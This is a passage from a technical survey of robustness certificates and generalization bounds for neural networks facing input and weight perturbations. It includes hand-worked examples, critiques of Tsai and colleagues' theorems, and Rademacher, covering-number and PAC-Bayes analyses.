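The product of the two radii is multiplied by d, so this term can be large even when both radii are small. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so r = 0.01 adds 7.84 to the norm of the first layer. If that norm was 5 before the perturbation, the product term is larger than the input term.

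The joint Theorem 2 lets every layer change. Its limit is the weight-only limit plus

ε(‖a‖₁ + 2d_L r_L) · (‖W_1‖_∞ + d_1 r_1) ⋯ (‖W_(L−1)‖_∞ + d_(L−1) r_(L−1)),

where d_m is the number of weights in a row of layer m. Multiplying this out gives the pure input term and a product of ε with every combination of the layers' radii. Because the weight-only part is the one from the earlier Theorem 2, the flaw carries over. In the small network above, the joint limit is 0.044 + 0.484ε, while an attacker can achieve 0.08(1 + ε). The limit is therefore too low for any ε below about 0.09. The same two parts also serve as penalties in the training method that Tsai and colleagues propose.

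### A two-layer network by hand

In this example, the input is x = (1, 0.5), the first-layer rows are (1, −1) and (0.5, 1), and the output difference is a = (1, 0.5). The hidden units compute 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the clean margin is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.0. The attacker may change each input coordinate by up to ε = 0.1 and each first-layer weight by up to r = 0.05, but not the output weights.

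Here ‖a‖₁ = 1.5, ‖x‖₁ = 1.5, ‖W_1‖_∞ = 2 and d = 2. The joint Theorem 1 allows a drop of

1.5 × (0.1 × 2 + 0.05 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.3 + 0.1125 + 0.015 = 0.4275.

To find the true worst drop, note that both inputs stay positive, so the attacker should lower all four weights by 0.05. The hidden units then compute 0.95x₁ − 1.05x₂ and 0.45x₁ + 0.95x₂. Neither reaches zero within the allowed range, so the margin is

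0.95x₁ − 1.05x₂ + 0.5(0.45x₁ + 0.95x₂) = 1.175x₁ − 0.575x₂.

The attacker minimizes this with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.6, which leaves a margin of 0.7125, so the true worst drop is 0.2875. The table splits each figure into the drop from inputs alone, the drop from weights alone, and the remainder, which arises only when the attacker perturbs both.

| Method | Inputs alone | Weights alone | Interaction | Total drop |
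|---|---|---|---|---|
| True worst case | 0.175 | 0.1125 | 0 | 0.2875 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0.275 | 0.1125 | −0.005 | 0.3825 |
| Joint Theorem 1 | 0.3 | 0.1125 | 0.015 | 0.4275 |

The theorem overstates the drop by 0.14, and 0.125 of that comes from the input term. Using the larger row sum, 2, for both hidden units adds 0.025, since the second unit's row sum is only 1.5. The other 0.1 comes from treating the hidden units as though each could receive a different input perturbation. The first unit falls most when x₂ rises and the second falls most when x₂ drops, but x₂ can't do both at once. Interval arithmetic avoids the 0.025 error but not the 0.1 error.

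The true interaction is zero for a similar reason. Lowering every first-layer weight by 0.05 reduces the margin in proportion to x₁ + x₂. The best input attack lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount, so this sum stays at 1.5. To make the product term nonzero, the attacker would have to raise both inputs, which would increase the margin by more than the interaction reduces it.

Since 0.4275 is below the clean margin of 1.0, the theorem guarantees that the two classes keep their order. At r = 0.05, this guarantee holds until ε reaches about 0.28. In fact, the margin of this network can never become negative, because both entries of a are positive and ReLU outputs cannot be negative. The error analysis does not show this because it uses only the sizes of errors, and so cannot account for units whose output is already zero.

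### How far the bound is exact

The example partly supports Tsai and colleagues' claim that their weight-only bound is exact, because the weight term equals the true drop of 0.1125. Each hidden unit has its own incoming weights, so the attacker can do the greatest damage to both units at once. The same holds for any attack on the layer just before the last one, as long as the units stay active. The joint bound is not exact even with two layers, because the units share their inputs.

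With one more layer, equality can also fail when only the weights are perturbed. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that equality needs special conditions, and they expect it in a three-layer case where the output weights are all positive, one class's row is larger than the other's in every entry, and the rows of the middle layer have equal absolute sums. These conditions do not guarantee equality. Let x = 1, let both first-layer weights be 1, let the middle rows be (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and let the output rows be (2, 2) and (1, 1). With r = 0.1 on the first layer, the bound is 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6. But the margin is the sum of the two middle outputs, which equals the sum of the two first-layer outputs, so it can change by at most 0.2. Each middle unit's output changes most when the first-layer errors have opposite signs, but those errors then cancel in the sum.

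The bound gets looser as the network gets deeper. With five copies of that middle layer in a row, and r reduced to 0.001 so that every unit stays active, the bound is 0.001 × 3⁵ × 2 = 0.486, while the true worst change is 0.002. Each extra copy triples the bound without affecting the true change. The bound on an input attack grows in the same way because it contains the same product of norms.

Multiplying the output difference a and the five matrices together before taking the norm would give 0.002. This shortcut is valid only while no ReLU switches on or off. For example, if a layer has weights 1 and −1 and the output weights are 1 and 1, the matrix product is 0, but with ReLUs in between the network computes |x|.

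Other norms change the factors but still leave a product. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) restates a lemma by Neyshabur and colleagues for inputs of length at most B and weight changes V_l:

change in output ≤ eB · ‖W_1‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_L‖₂ · Σ_l ‖V_l‖₂/‖W_l‖₂,

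provided that ‖V_l‖₂ is at most ‖W_l‖₂/L for every layer. The constant e, about 2.72, covers the way changes in several layers reinforce each other. In the two-layer example the spectral norms are 1.5 and 1.118, B is 1.118 and ‖V_1‖₂ is at most 0.1. The lemma then allows a change of 0.34 from weights alone, three times the true 0.1125. Its advantage is that it covers changes in all layers with one short formula, in terms of each layer's relative change.

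### Certificates for individual predictions

To certify a prediction, one looks for the largest r at which it provably stays the same, rather than bounding the change in output for a fixed r. Weng and colleagues do this without multiplying norms. They first find the range [l, u] of each unit's weighted sum. If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU is linear there and needs no approximation. If the range includes zero, they enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 3, for example, the slope is 0.75 and the lines are 0.75 apart vertically.

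Chaining these lines through the layers encloses each class score between two linear functions of the perturbed weights. Because these functions are linear, their worst case over the weight ball has a closed form. A bisection search then finds the largest radius at which the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. For attacks on several layers, the paper combines this method with interval arithmetic.

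Bounding each class's score separately can also overestimate the possible drop in the margin. In the two-layer example, let the output rows be (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), which have the required difference. The worst weight change for the first score lowers it by 0.1875, and a different change raises the second by 0.075. The certificate must therefore allow for a total drop of 0.2625, although no single change lowers the margin by more than 0.1125. The margin theorems avoid this overestimate because they subtract one row from the other before bounding the change.

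Weng and colleagues compared their certified radii with an actual attack on ten-layer networks. The attack makes the network misclassify chosen images while keeping most other predictions intact. These are the results on MNIST, with the ratio added:

| Attacked layer | Certified radius | Largest weight change in the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 170 |
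| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 1,800 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 21,000 |

Weng and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable. The attack sizes support this only weakly, since they fall by less than half from layer 10 to layer 7, while the certified radius falls by a factor of about 4,000. Most of that fall probably reflects the looser approximation at earlier layers, which they also mention. The ratio of attack size to certified radius exaggerates the looseness somewhat, because an attack that must leave the classification of other images unchanged is not the smallest possible one. Even so, a certified radius of 0.000002 is of little use against rounding, which changes weights by much more.

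Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive an exact formula for attacks on one layer. If the layer receives z and its weighted sums must shift by Δ to produce a chosen output, the smallest weight change that works has Euclidean length ‖Δ‖/‖z‖. They tested the formula on a five-layer network with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of removing them, so the calculation can run backwards from the output. For the fourth layer, the formula gave a minimum weight change of 0.104. A numerical search found an attack that changed the prediction with a weight change of 0.110, but found none with 0.090. The formula is exact only for the chosen output, and another output that also changes the class might need a smaller weight change.

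For attacks on several layers, Evans and Tanner prove that a change of class requires

margin ≤ √2 · Λ · ‖change in weights‖₂,

where Λ limits how fast the scores can change as the weights move. In the worst case Λ grows exponentially with depth, but in a ten-layer network they found the resulting limit much closer to the exact single-layer value than that growth would suggest. This network was linear, so they could multiply the later matrices before taking the norm, and the result is no evidence that a product of separate norms would do as well.

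Evans and Tanner also tried the inequality on a much larger network, ResNet18, by pruning it (setting some of its weights to zero). For one image with a margin of 2.55, the inequality ruled out a change of class with 10% of the weights pruned but not with 11%. The class actually changed at 17%. By then the margin had dropped by 5.38, while the right side of the inequality was 72.87. They estimated Λ from the slope at particular weights, and the slope may be steeper elsewhere between the original and pruned weights, so the 10% threshold is an estimate rather than a strict guarantee.

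Recent certificates still tend to cover only one kind of perturbation. Evans and Tanner consider only changes to the weights. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses limits on how fast margins can change to certify predictions against input changes, with the weights held fixed. It also proves in the programming language Dafny that the certifier is correct. Interval arithmetic can handle both kinds of perturbation at once, as the two-layer example shows, but its bounds also become looser with depth.

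Separate certificates for inputs and weights cannot simply be combined, because a network can withstand each change alone and fail under both. Evans and Tanner deliberately trained networks to fail this way. They added a white square to the corner of CIFAR-10 images and compressed the last layer's weight matrix in a VGG16 network from rank 10 to rank 8. The network assigned 10.1% of the marked images to the attacker's chosen class before compression, about the share that belongs there, and 96.2% after. Its accuracy on unmarked images fell only from 85.9% to 85.1%. A visible square lies outside any small input ball, and ordinary training would not produce such a strong interaction, but testing either change alone would have missed this failure.

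## Bounds from Rademacher complexity

A certificate limits the damage a perturbation can do to one prediction of a trained network, whereas a generalization bound must cover unseen inputs, even though training fitted the weights to the sample. The Rademacher theorem gives such a bound if we can bound the complexity of the class of worst-case losses. For linear classifiers, a short calculation gives this complexity almost exactly. For deep networks, the bounds derived below are far too large to guarantee anything at realistic sample sizes, but they show which quantities matter.

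### Linear classifiers under input attack

A linear classifier with labels y = ±1 predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, so its margin is y⟨w, x⟩. As with the fast gradient sign method, the best ℓ∞ attack moves every coordinate by the full ε, and coordinate j then costs the margin ε|w_j|, so

min over x′ in B(x, ε) of y⟨w, x′⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁.

The ℓ1 norm appears because it is dual to the ℓ∞ norm, meaning that ‖w‖₁ is the largest value ⟨w, δ⟩ can take when no entry of δ exceeds 1 in absolute value. An ℓ2 attack would subtract ε‖w‖₂ instead.

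The penalty ε‖w‖₁ is the same for every example. The Rademacher complexity of the attacked margins is therefore

(1/n) E_σ[ sup over w of ( ⟨w, Σ_i σ_i y_i x_i⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ Σ_i σ_i ) ].

Without the penalty, this is the clean complexity. With it, the class gains something whenever the random signs have a negative sum, because a w with a large ‖w‖₁ then raises the total. Yin and colleagues consider all w with ‖w‖_p ≤ W. The largest ‖w‖₁ in this class is W·d^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and a vector whose entries all have the same size attains it. Since n random signs typically add up to about √n in size,

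adversarial complexity ≤ clean complexity + εW·d^(1/q)/√n.

The attack cannot lower the complexity. Flipping every σ_i and replacing w by −w leaves the first part of the sum unchanged but reverses the sign of the penalty. For a fixed w, the penalty therefore averages to zero over the two cases, and choosing the best w separately in each case cannot lower the average. Yin and colleagues also prove that the adversarial complexity is at least a constant times the added term, so no better proof can remove the factor d^(1/q). The constant is about 0.4 for large n, because the sum of the signs has an average absolute value of about 0.8√n and increases the supremum only half the time.

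CIFAR-10 has d = 3,072 pixel values per image and n = 50,000 training images. With ε = 8/255, the added term is

- for p = 2: 0.0314 × 55.4 / 223.6 × W = 0.0078W;
- for p = 1: 0.0314 × 1 / 223.6 × W = 0.00014W.

For the same W, the ℓ1 line gives a number 55 times smaller, but W limits the ℓ1 norm in that line and the ℓ2 norm in the other. A vector with 3,072 equal weights has an ℓ1 norm 55 times its ℓ2 norm, so both lines then give the same number. The ℓ1 bound is better only for sparse classifiers. With 30 equal nonzero weights, for example, it gives a tenth of the ℓ2 figure. This is the argument for the ℓ1 penalty that Yin and colleagues recommend in training.

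The added term is also small compared with the clean complexity. For p = 2, the clean complexity is at most W times the typical length of an input, divided by √n. If pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, an image has length 27.7 and the clean complexity is up to about 0.124W, so the attack adds only 6%. The length of such an image also grows with √d, so the clean complexity implicitly contains the same factor. The added term therefore does little to explain why robust gaps on CIFAR-10 are so much larger than clean ones.

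The margin is a better candidate. The theorem needs a loss with a bounded slope, usually the ramp loss, which is 1 for margins below 0, 0 for margins above κ, and linear in between. The bound multiplies the complexity by the steepness of this loss, 1/κ. An attack can reduce the margin of a classifier with ‖w‖₂ = 1 and equal weights by 1.74, so the bound must either use a smaller κ or count more training examples as failures.

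With K classes, the attack lowers the margin between classes y and y′ by exactly ε‖w_y − w_y′‖₁. The added term in Yin and colleagues' bound is then K√K times larger, or about 32 times for ten classes.

Unlike Rademacher complexity, the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not increase under attack, according to a proof by Cullina and others that Yin and colleagues mention. The VC dimension is the largest number of points the classifiers can label in every possible way. It depends on the number of weights but not their size, so it does not reflect the harmful effect of a large ‖w‖₁.

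### Why deep networks are harder

For ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most s, Yin and colleagues prove that the adversarial complexity is at least a constant times

s( ‖X‖_F/n + ε√(d/n) ),

where ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel values in the sample. They contrast the √d here with clean bounds that contain only the logarithm of the dimension. The comparison is less stark for dense images, since ‖X‖_F/n is then about 0.5√(d/n) and the ratio of the two terms is again 6%.

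An upper bound is harder because the worst input has no formula. The usual proofs also fail under attack. They go through the network one layer at a time, treating the earlier layers' outputs on the training examples as fixed and bounding the range of outputs the next layer can produce from them. Xiao and colleagues explain that the worst input depends on every layer, including the later ones, so adding a layer changes the inputs on which the proof has already bounded the earlier layers.

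One approach replaces the worst-case loss with a surrogate that contains no maximum. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues use a semidefinite relaxation, a convex problem whose solution overestimates the attack's effect. The attack then adds 2εb₁b₂/(κ√n) to the bound, where b₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the first layer's weights and b₂ is a similar norm of the second layer's weights. The dimension does not appear in this term.

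Khim and Loh's 2018 function transformation works for deeper networks. It turns the network into a tree and lets the attacker choose a separate input perturbation for every path, which makes the maximum easy to compute at each leaf. In the two-layer network worked out by hand earlier, this gives an input drop of 0.275, while the true drop is 0.175. Gao and Wang instead use the loss after a single step of the fast gradient sign method. One step may miss the worst input, so a bound on this loss does not cover stronger attacks.

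Mustafa and colleagues (2022) keep the true loss and replace each ball with a fine grid of inputs, which they treat as extra training examples. The grid is very large, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of its size, which grows in proportion to d.

Compression arguments replace the trained network with one from a finite list. The complexity bound √(2 log M / n) for M functions holds unchanged for worst-case losses, but with 50,000 examples it is below 1/2 only if the network can be described in about 9,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte. The compressed network must also behave like the original at every point in the perturbation ball around each training input, not only at the input itself.

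*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) considers networks that stay close to their initial weights. Its proof splits the output under attack into the clean output and the change that the perturbation causes. Taking the worst case of that change separately for each network would give a term that grows with the width and does not shrink with n. The proof avoids this term because the same perturbation has similar effects on nearby networks.

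### Covering numbers

Xiao and colleagues also compare nearby networks, but without requiring them to be close to initialization. They use a cover, which is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class lies within ζ of one on the list. If the list has N members and the losses lie between 0 and 1, then

complexity ≤ ζ + √(2 log N / n).

Dudley's integral improves on this by combining covers at many values of ζ.

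To build a cover for worst-case losses, one has to compare two networks whose worst inputs differ. Suppose that network 1 has the higher worst-case loss on some example, and let x* be its worst input. Network 2's worst-case loss is at least its loss at x*. The two worst-case losses therefore differ by at most

ℓ(f₁(x*), y) − ℓ(f₂(x*), y),

which is a difference between ordinary losses at one shared input. Xiao and colleagues call this input an intermediate adversarial example. Nobody needs to know where it is, only that it lies in the ball.

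In the one-dimensional example, the score is wx, with |w| ≤ M and |x| ≤ B. The attacked scores for two weights w₁ and w₂ differ by at most |w₁ − w₂|(B + ε), so M(B + ε)/ζ evenly spaced weights form a cover at scale ζ. With M = B = 1, ε = 0.03 and ζ = 0.01, the cover needs 103 weights, compared with 100 for clean scores. For a loss of slope 1 and n = 10,000, the complexity is at most 0.01 + 0.030 = 0.040 for both attacked and clean scores.

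For a deep network, the proof covers each weight matrix separately instead of covering the layer's outputs, so it never has to hold a layer's inputs fixed. The price is that the number of weights P enters the bound. For K classes, ReLU layers and Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared weights) of at most M_j, the result is

complexity ≤ (48/(κ√n)) · c · (B + ε) · √(P log(3L)) · M_1 ⋯ M_L.

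For ℓ2 attacks, c = 1 and B is the largest length of an input. For ℓ∞ attacks, c = √d and B is the largest pixel value. Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for some activation function and dataset, the complexity is at least of order (B + ε)M_1 ⋯ M_L/√n. A better proof could therefore reduce the dependence on depth and width, but in general it could not remove the product of norms.

For a four-layer MNIST network with 110,912 weights, n = 60,000 and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1, the complexity bound is about 3,170·M_1 ⋯ M_4/κ, and it enters the theorem with a factor of 2. A larger κ reduces this term, but no margin can exceed √2 × 28 × M_1 ⋯ M_4, since no image has Euclidean norm above 28. If κ exceeds that limit, every training example counts as a failure. Otherwise, the complexity term is at least 160. The bound is therefore vacuous whatever the weights are. Reducing the complexity term to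 1 would require at least 1.5 billion images.

Xiao and colleagues use the bound to examine which factors make robust generalization gaps larger, and do not present it as a usable error estimate. They acknowledge earlier evidence that Rademacher complexity is large for such networks. They set M_j to the norms of the trained network, although strictly the class must be fixed before seeing the data. The usual fix is to apply the theorem to a grid of possible norms and divide δ among them, which adds only a small logarithmic term.

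*Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) applies the same tools, covers of the parameter space and Dudley's integral, to more specialized networks whose layers imitate the steps of an optimization algorithm.

### Overfitting sets a lower limit

For models that overfit noisy labels, More and colleagues show that the complexity cannot be small. By the Rademacher theorem, a large gap requires a large complexity, so their lower bound on the input-robust gap also limits the complexity from below. With σ² and L as before, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

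complexity ≥ ½[ σ² − (√R̂(0,0) + Lε)² − 4√(log(1/δ)/2n) ].

The factor 4 appears because the squared losses can be as large as 4. In the earlier example, with σ² = 0.25 and a clean sample risk of 0.04, the guaranteed gap was 0.16. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the complexity is then at least 0.056, so any Rademacher bound for this class must allow a gap of at least 0.11.

At ε = 0 the guaranteed gap is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21, which is larger than 0.16, so the attack does not cause this gap. The guarantee weakens as ε grows, because the attack may also raise the sample risk, and it disappears once Lε reaches 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The result shows that ordinary overfitting persists under attack, but it does not explain why robust gaps exceed clean ones.

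More and colleagues use the bound to connect robust generalization to Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness. According to this law, a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly, meaning with a small L, than to fit it at all. A later extension to arbitrary distributions shows that L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), and More and colleagues find the same rate for attacked losses.

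For the class of L-Lipschitz functions with squared loss, an attack can at most double the complexity bound, whatever the dimension. On each example, the attacked loss is the larger of two clean losses, one for the model's highest output in the ball around x and one for its lowest. As functions of x, the highest and lowest outputs are also L-Lipschitz, so both belong to the original class. This argument does not apply to linear classifiers, because the worst case of a linear function over a ball is no longer linear in x and y together.

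For images, the rate n^(1/d) hardly forces L to grow, since it equals 1.004 with 50,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions. More and colleagues also restrict their analysis to models with small losses, and the limit on L then does depend on ε.

### Theorem 4 of Tsai and colleagues

For weight attacks, the main result is Theorem 4 of Tsai and colleagues. It covers an attacker who changes one layer N, each weight by at most r, with a separate change for each example. Their margin theorem limits the damage, and they simplify this limit to

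Ψ(x) = 2r · C · ‖x‖₁.

C is a product of norms of the other layers, with the largest column sum for each layer before N and the largest row sum for each layer after it. Column sums suit the earlier layers because they limit how much a layer can increase the ℓ1 norm of its input. The factor 2 comes from bounding the difference between two rows of the last layer by twice the largest row.

The surrogate loss is the ramp loss applied to the margin minus Ψ(x). It is at least 1 whenever some allowed weight change causes an error, and it is 0 when the margin is at least κ + Ψ(x). With S for the share of training examples whose margin is at most κ + Ψ(x), Theorem 4 says that with probability at least 1 − δ

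R_each(0,r) ≤ S + (1/κ)(standard term + added term) + 3√(log(2/δ)/2n).

The standard term is a 2017 bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky on the complexity of clean margins. Apart from a negligible 4/n^(3/2), it equals

(60 log(n) log(2h)/n) · ‖X‖_F · s_1 ⋯ s_L · ( Σ_j (b_j/s_j)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where h is the largest dimension in the network, s_j limits the spectral norm of layer j and b_j limits the sum of the lengths of its rows.

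The added term is the complexity of Ψ. This is easy to bound because the weights affect Ψ only through the single number C. Whatever the network, Ψ is a multiple of ‖x‖₁, so the class can adjust only the multiple when it tries to match the random signs. The result is

added term = 2rC√(Σ_i ‖x_i‖₁²)/n,

with C at its largest value in the class. Written differently, it is the typical size of Ψ divided by √n. With n = 1,000 and a typical Ψ of 10κ, the added term contributes 10/31.6 = 0.32 to the bound. But an example then needs a margin above 11κ to stay out of S. The attack therefore costs much more through S, which does not shrink as n grows, than through the added complexity.

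The factor of 1/κ in the paper's theorem is valid for the added term, but the standard term needs 2/κ. The proof shows that the complexity of the surrogate losses is at most 1/κ times the sum of the two terms, and the Rademacher theorem multiplies this complexity by 2, so the proof gives 2/κ for both. The added term can keep 1/κ because C is never negative, so a large C increases the supremum only when the random sum has the right sign, which happens half the time. This saves a factor of 2 that the proof does not use, and the standard term has no such saving.

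The theorem is also stated for an attack on the last layer, but Ψ is wrong in that case. Such an attack can change the margin by 2r‖z_(L−1)‖₁, whatever the last layer's weights are, but Ψ multiplies this by the largest row sum of that layer. If the largest row sum is 0.5, Ψ may account for only half of the possible change. Removing that factor fixes the problem.

The appendix extends the theorem to attacks on several layers. The extended formula adds r to each weight, the same step that made the multi-layer margin theorem fail. For ReLU networks, this step does not invalidate the extension, because the formula multiplies column sums instead of tracking one perturbed network. A negative weight can only reduce a ReLU output, so the column sum of the raised weights still limits the growth of the ℓ1 norm.

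### Attacking inputs and weights together

The joint bounds below are derivations from the results above, not published theorems.

**Derivation for a shared weight change.** Once the attacker has fixed the weight change v, the network with weights w + v faces only an input attack. Let v* be the change that is worst for the population. The joint population risk equals R(ε,0) at w + v*. The joint sample risk is at least R̂(ε,0) at w + v*, because the attacker on the sample could also have chosen v*. Subtracting gives

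R_shared(ε,r) − R̂_shared(ε,r) ≤ max over v of [ R(ε,0) − R̂(ε,0) at w + v ].

The joint gap at w is therefore at most the largest input-robust gap among weights within r of w. For the threshold classifier with training points at ±0.5, both quantities equal 0.065. With the points at ±0.1, the largest input-robust gap is 0.05 and the joint gap is −0.435, so the bound can also be loose.

Any bound that holds for every network in a class under input attack also covers the shared joint attack if the class contains all the perturbed networks. In the bound of Xiao and colleagues, this means increasing each M_j by the largest norm of a weight change in that layer. For a relative ball with r = 0.005, the product of norms grows by a factor of 1.005^L, an increase of about 5% for ten layers. An element-wise ball can increase the norms much more. If r = 0.01 and a layer has 100,352 weights, the change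 can have norm 3.17, which would add 32% to a layer of norm 10.

**Derivation for per-example weight changes.** Here the approach of Tsai and colleagues works with a different damage limit. The joint margin theorem for an attack on the input and the first layer limits the damage to

Ψ_joint(x) = A·ε(‖W_1‖_∞ + dr) + A·r‖x‖₁,

where A is twice the largest row sum of the last layer times the row-sum norms of the layers between. The first part is the same for every example, and the second is a multiple of ‖x‖₁. Subtracting both from the margin inside the ramp loss, and bounding their complexities as before, gives

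R_each(ε,r) ≤ S_joint + (2/κ) × clean margin complexity + A·ε(‖W_1‖_∞ + dr)/(κ√n) + A·r·D/(κ√n) + 3√(log(2/δ)/2n).

S_joint is the fraction of training examples whose margin is at most κ + Ψ_joint(x), and D is the root mean square of ‖x_i‖₁. A and ‖W_1‖_∞ take their largest values in the class. The joint attack adds two terms of order 1/√n to the bound.

In the two-layer network from the previous section, Ψ_joint was 0.315 + 0.1125 = 0.4275, with A = ‖a‖₁ because there are only two classes. Suppose these norms are the limits of the hypothesis class and other inputs are about the same size. With κ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the two new terms are 0.0063 and 0.0023, which add up to less than 0.01, well below the sampling term of 0.041. As with weight attacks alone, the main effect is on the loss measured on the sample, because an example now needs a margin above 0.93 to pass. This network's margin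 of 1.0 is only just large enough.

S_joint overestimates the sample risk, as S does, but the covering argument avoids this overestimate. With an element-wise weight ball, the same weight change and altered input can be applied to two networks, so their worst-case losses still differ by at most the difference between their losses under one shared perturbation. The rest of the proof holds with each M_j increased as above. This bounds the true joint gap for the ramp loss, up to constants, even when each example has its own weight change. The step needs more care for a relative ball, because a weight change allowed for one network may be slightly too large for the other.

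### The claim that the bounds are non-vacuous

In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter found that norm-based bounds such as Bartlett's can increase as the training set grows, even though the test error falls. Such bounds cannot explain why more data helps. Tsai and colleagues respond that their own generalization bounds are non-vacuous.

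To test whether this also happens in their setting, Tsai and colleagues trained networks on MNIST samples of increasing size and measured the product of the layers' spectral norms and the spectral norm of the layers' product. With standard training, both rose with sample size. With their training loss, which penalizes large norms and large weight-attack damage, both fell along with the test error. They fell even without the explicit norm penalty, probably because the damage limit is itself a product of norms.

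This at least partly answers the point about direction. But a bound is non-vacuous only if it is below 1, and Tsai and colleagues don't report the value of the full bound. Norm products also mean little on their own, because the bound depends on their ratio to the margin. Their networks have four layers and no bias terms, so halving every weight divides both the norm product and every margin by 16 without changing any prediction.

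The formula in Theorem 4 shows how far the bound is from 1. Their main generalization experiment used n = 1,000 images, with a largest dimension of 784. The last factor of the standard term is at least 4^(3/2) = 8, because b_j is never smaller than s_j. The standard term divided by κ is then at least

60 × 6.91 × 7.36 × 8 / √1,000 ≈ 770

times the typical input length times s_1 ⋯ s_4/κ. No margin can exceed √2 times its input's length times s_1 ⋯ s_4, so a κ large enough to bring this term below 1 would put essentially every training example into S. The bound is therefore vacuous for any weights, even before doubling the standard term. It would need about three billion examples to have a chance of falling below 1. Norms that shrink during training cannot change this, since the limit on the margin shrinks with them.

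Nagarajan and Kolter also raise a problem that better norms would not solve. They construct classifiers, trained by gradient descent, that have almost no error on new data but for which every uniform convergence bound is close to 1. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap for all functions in a class at once, as the Rademacher theorem does. These bounds stay close to 1 even when the class contains only the functions that training would produce. The examples are special constructions, so useful Rademacher bounds may still exist for other networks, but a downward trend in norm products is not evidence that they do.

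## PAC-Bayes bounds and the role of perturbed weights

A Rademacher bound must hold for every network in a class, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound covers only a distribution of weights centred on the trained ones. The PAC-Bayes bound can therefore be tighter when small changes to the weights barely affect the network's output. However, it bounds the average error of networks drawn at random from that distribution, while people use the network with the trained weights. To extend the bound to that network, the proofs add random noise to the trained weights and show that the output barely changes. They do this even when an attacker can change only the inputs. In that case the noise is only a step in the proof, and the theorem gives no guarantee if someone alters the stored weights.

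### From random weights to the trained network

Neyshabur and colleagues developed this argument for clean inputs in 2017, and Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, restate it and extend it to input attacks. Let w be the trained weights and u Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight. Write R̂_κ(0,0) for the share of training examples on which the true class beats its closest rival by at most κ. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every pairwise margin by less than κ/2 on every possible input. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

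R(0,0) ≤ R̂_κ(0,0) + 4√( (KL + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) ),

where KL is the divergence of the noisy weights w + u from the prior.

The proof first discards every noise draw that changes some margin by κ/2 or more. This removes at most half of the draws and raises the divergence to at most 2(KL + 1). For any remaining draw, if the trained network misclassifies a new input, its margin there is at most 0, so the noisy network's margin is below κ/2. On the training examples, wherever the noisy network's margin is at most κ/2, the trained network's margin is below κ. Half of κ therefore covers the change in margin on new data, and the other half covers the change on training data. The PAC-Bayes theorem links these two steps by relating the noisy network's results on new data to its results on the training sample.

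A classifier with one weight shows the trade-off. Let the score be wx with w = 1 and |x| ≤ 1, and let κ = 0.5. The noise must stay below 0.25 at least half the time, so σ can be as large as 0.37. With a prior centred at 0 and the same σ, the divergence is w²/(2σ²), or about 3.6. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.168. Smaller noise would also meet the condition, but halving σ would quadruple the divergence. The tightest bound therefore uses the largest noise that the margins allow, which is larger for a flatter network.

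### The spectral argument for clean inputs

For a deep network, the question is how large σ can be. Neyshabur and colleagues first rescale the layers of a ReLU network so that all L of them have the same spectral norm β, which leaves the function unchanged. Their perturbation lemma, quoted earlier for weight attacks, then limits the change in any pairwise margin to

2eB · β^(L−1) · (‖U_1‖₂ + … + ‖U_L‖₂),

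where B is the greatest length of an input and U_l is the noise in layer l. A random matrix of width h rarely stretches any vector much. With probability at least 1/2, every ‖U_l‖₂ is at most σ√(2h ln(4Lh)). Setting the resulting change in margin to κ/2 gives the largest allowed σ.

With a prior centred at zero, the divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²). Substituting σ gives a divergence of order B²L²h ln(Lh)Φ/κ², where

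Φ = ‖W_1‖₂² ⋯ ‖W_L‖₂² · Σ_l ‖W_l‖_F²/‖W_l‖₂²,

and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The product measures how far the network can stretch an input. Each ratio in the sum lies between 1 and the rank of the layer, and is small when the layer acts mainly along a few directions. Shifting scale from one layer to another changes neither part, so this bound escapes the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against raw sharpness.

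The prior must not depend on the training data, but the best σ depends on β, which training determines. The proof therefore uses a grid of values for β, like the grid of norms in the previous section.

### When the weights move, the worst input moves too

The worst input in the perturbation ball depends on the network's weights. Adding noise to the weights changes the function and may also move the worst input to a different part of the ball. The output at the new worst input can then differ greatly from the output at the old one, however small the noise is.

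Suppose the ball around an image contains two inputs with small margins. At the first, the true class scores 5.30 and its rival 5.00, for a margin of 0.30. At the second, the scores are 1.31 and 1.00, for a margin of 0.31. A slight weight change raises the true class's score at the first input to 5.32. The second input now has the smallest margin, which makes it the worst input. Both scores at the worst input have therefore dropped by about 4, but the worst margin has only risen from 0.30 to 0.31.

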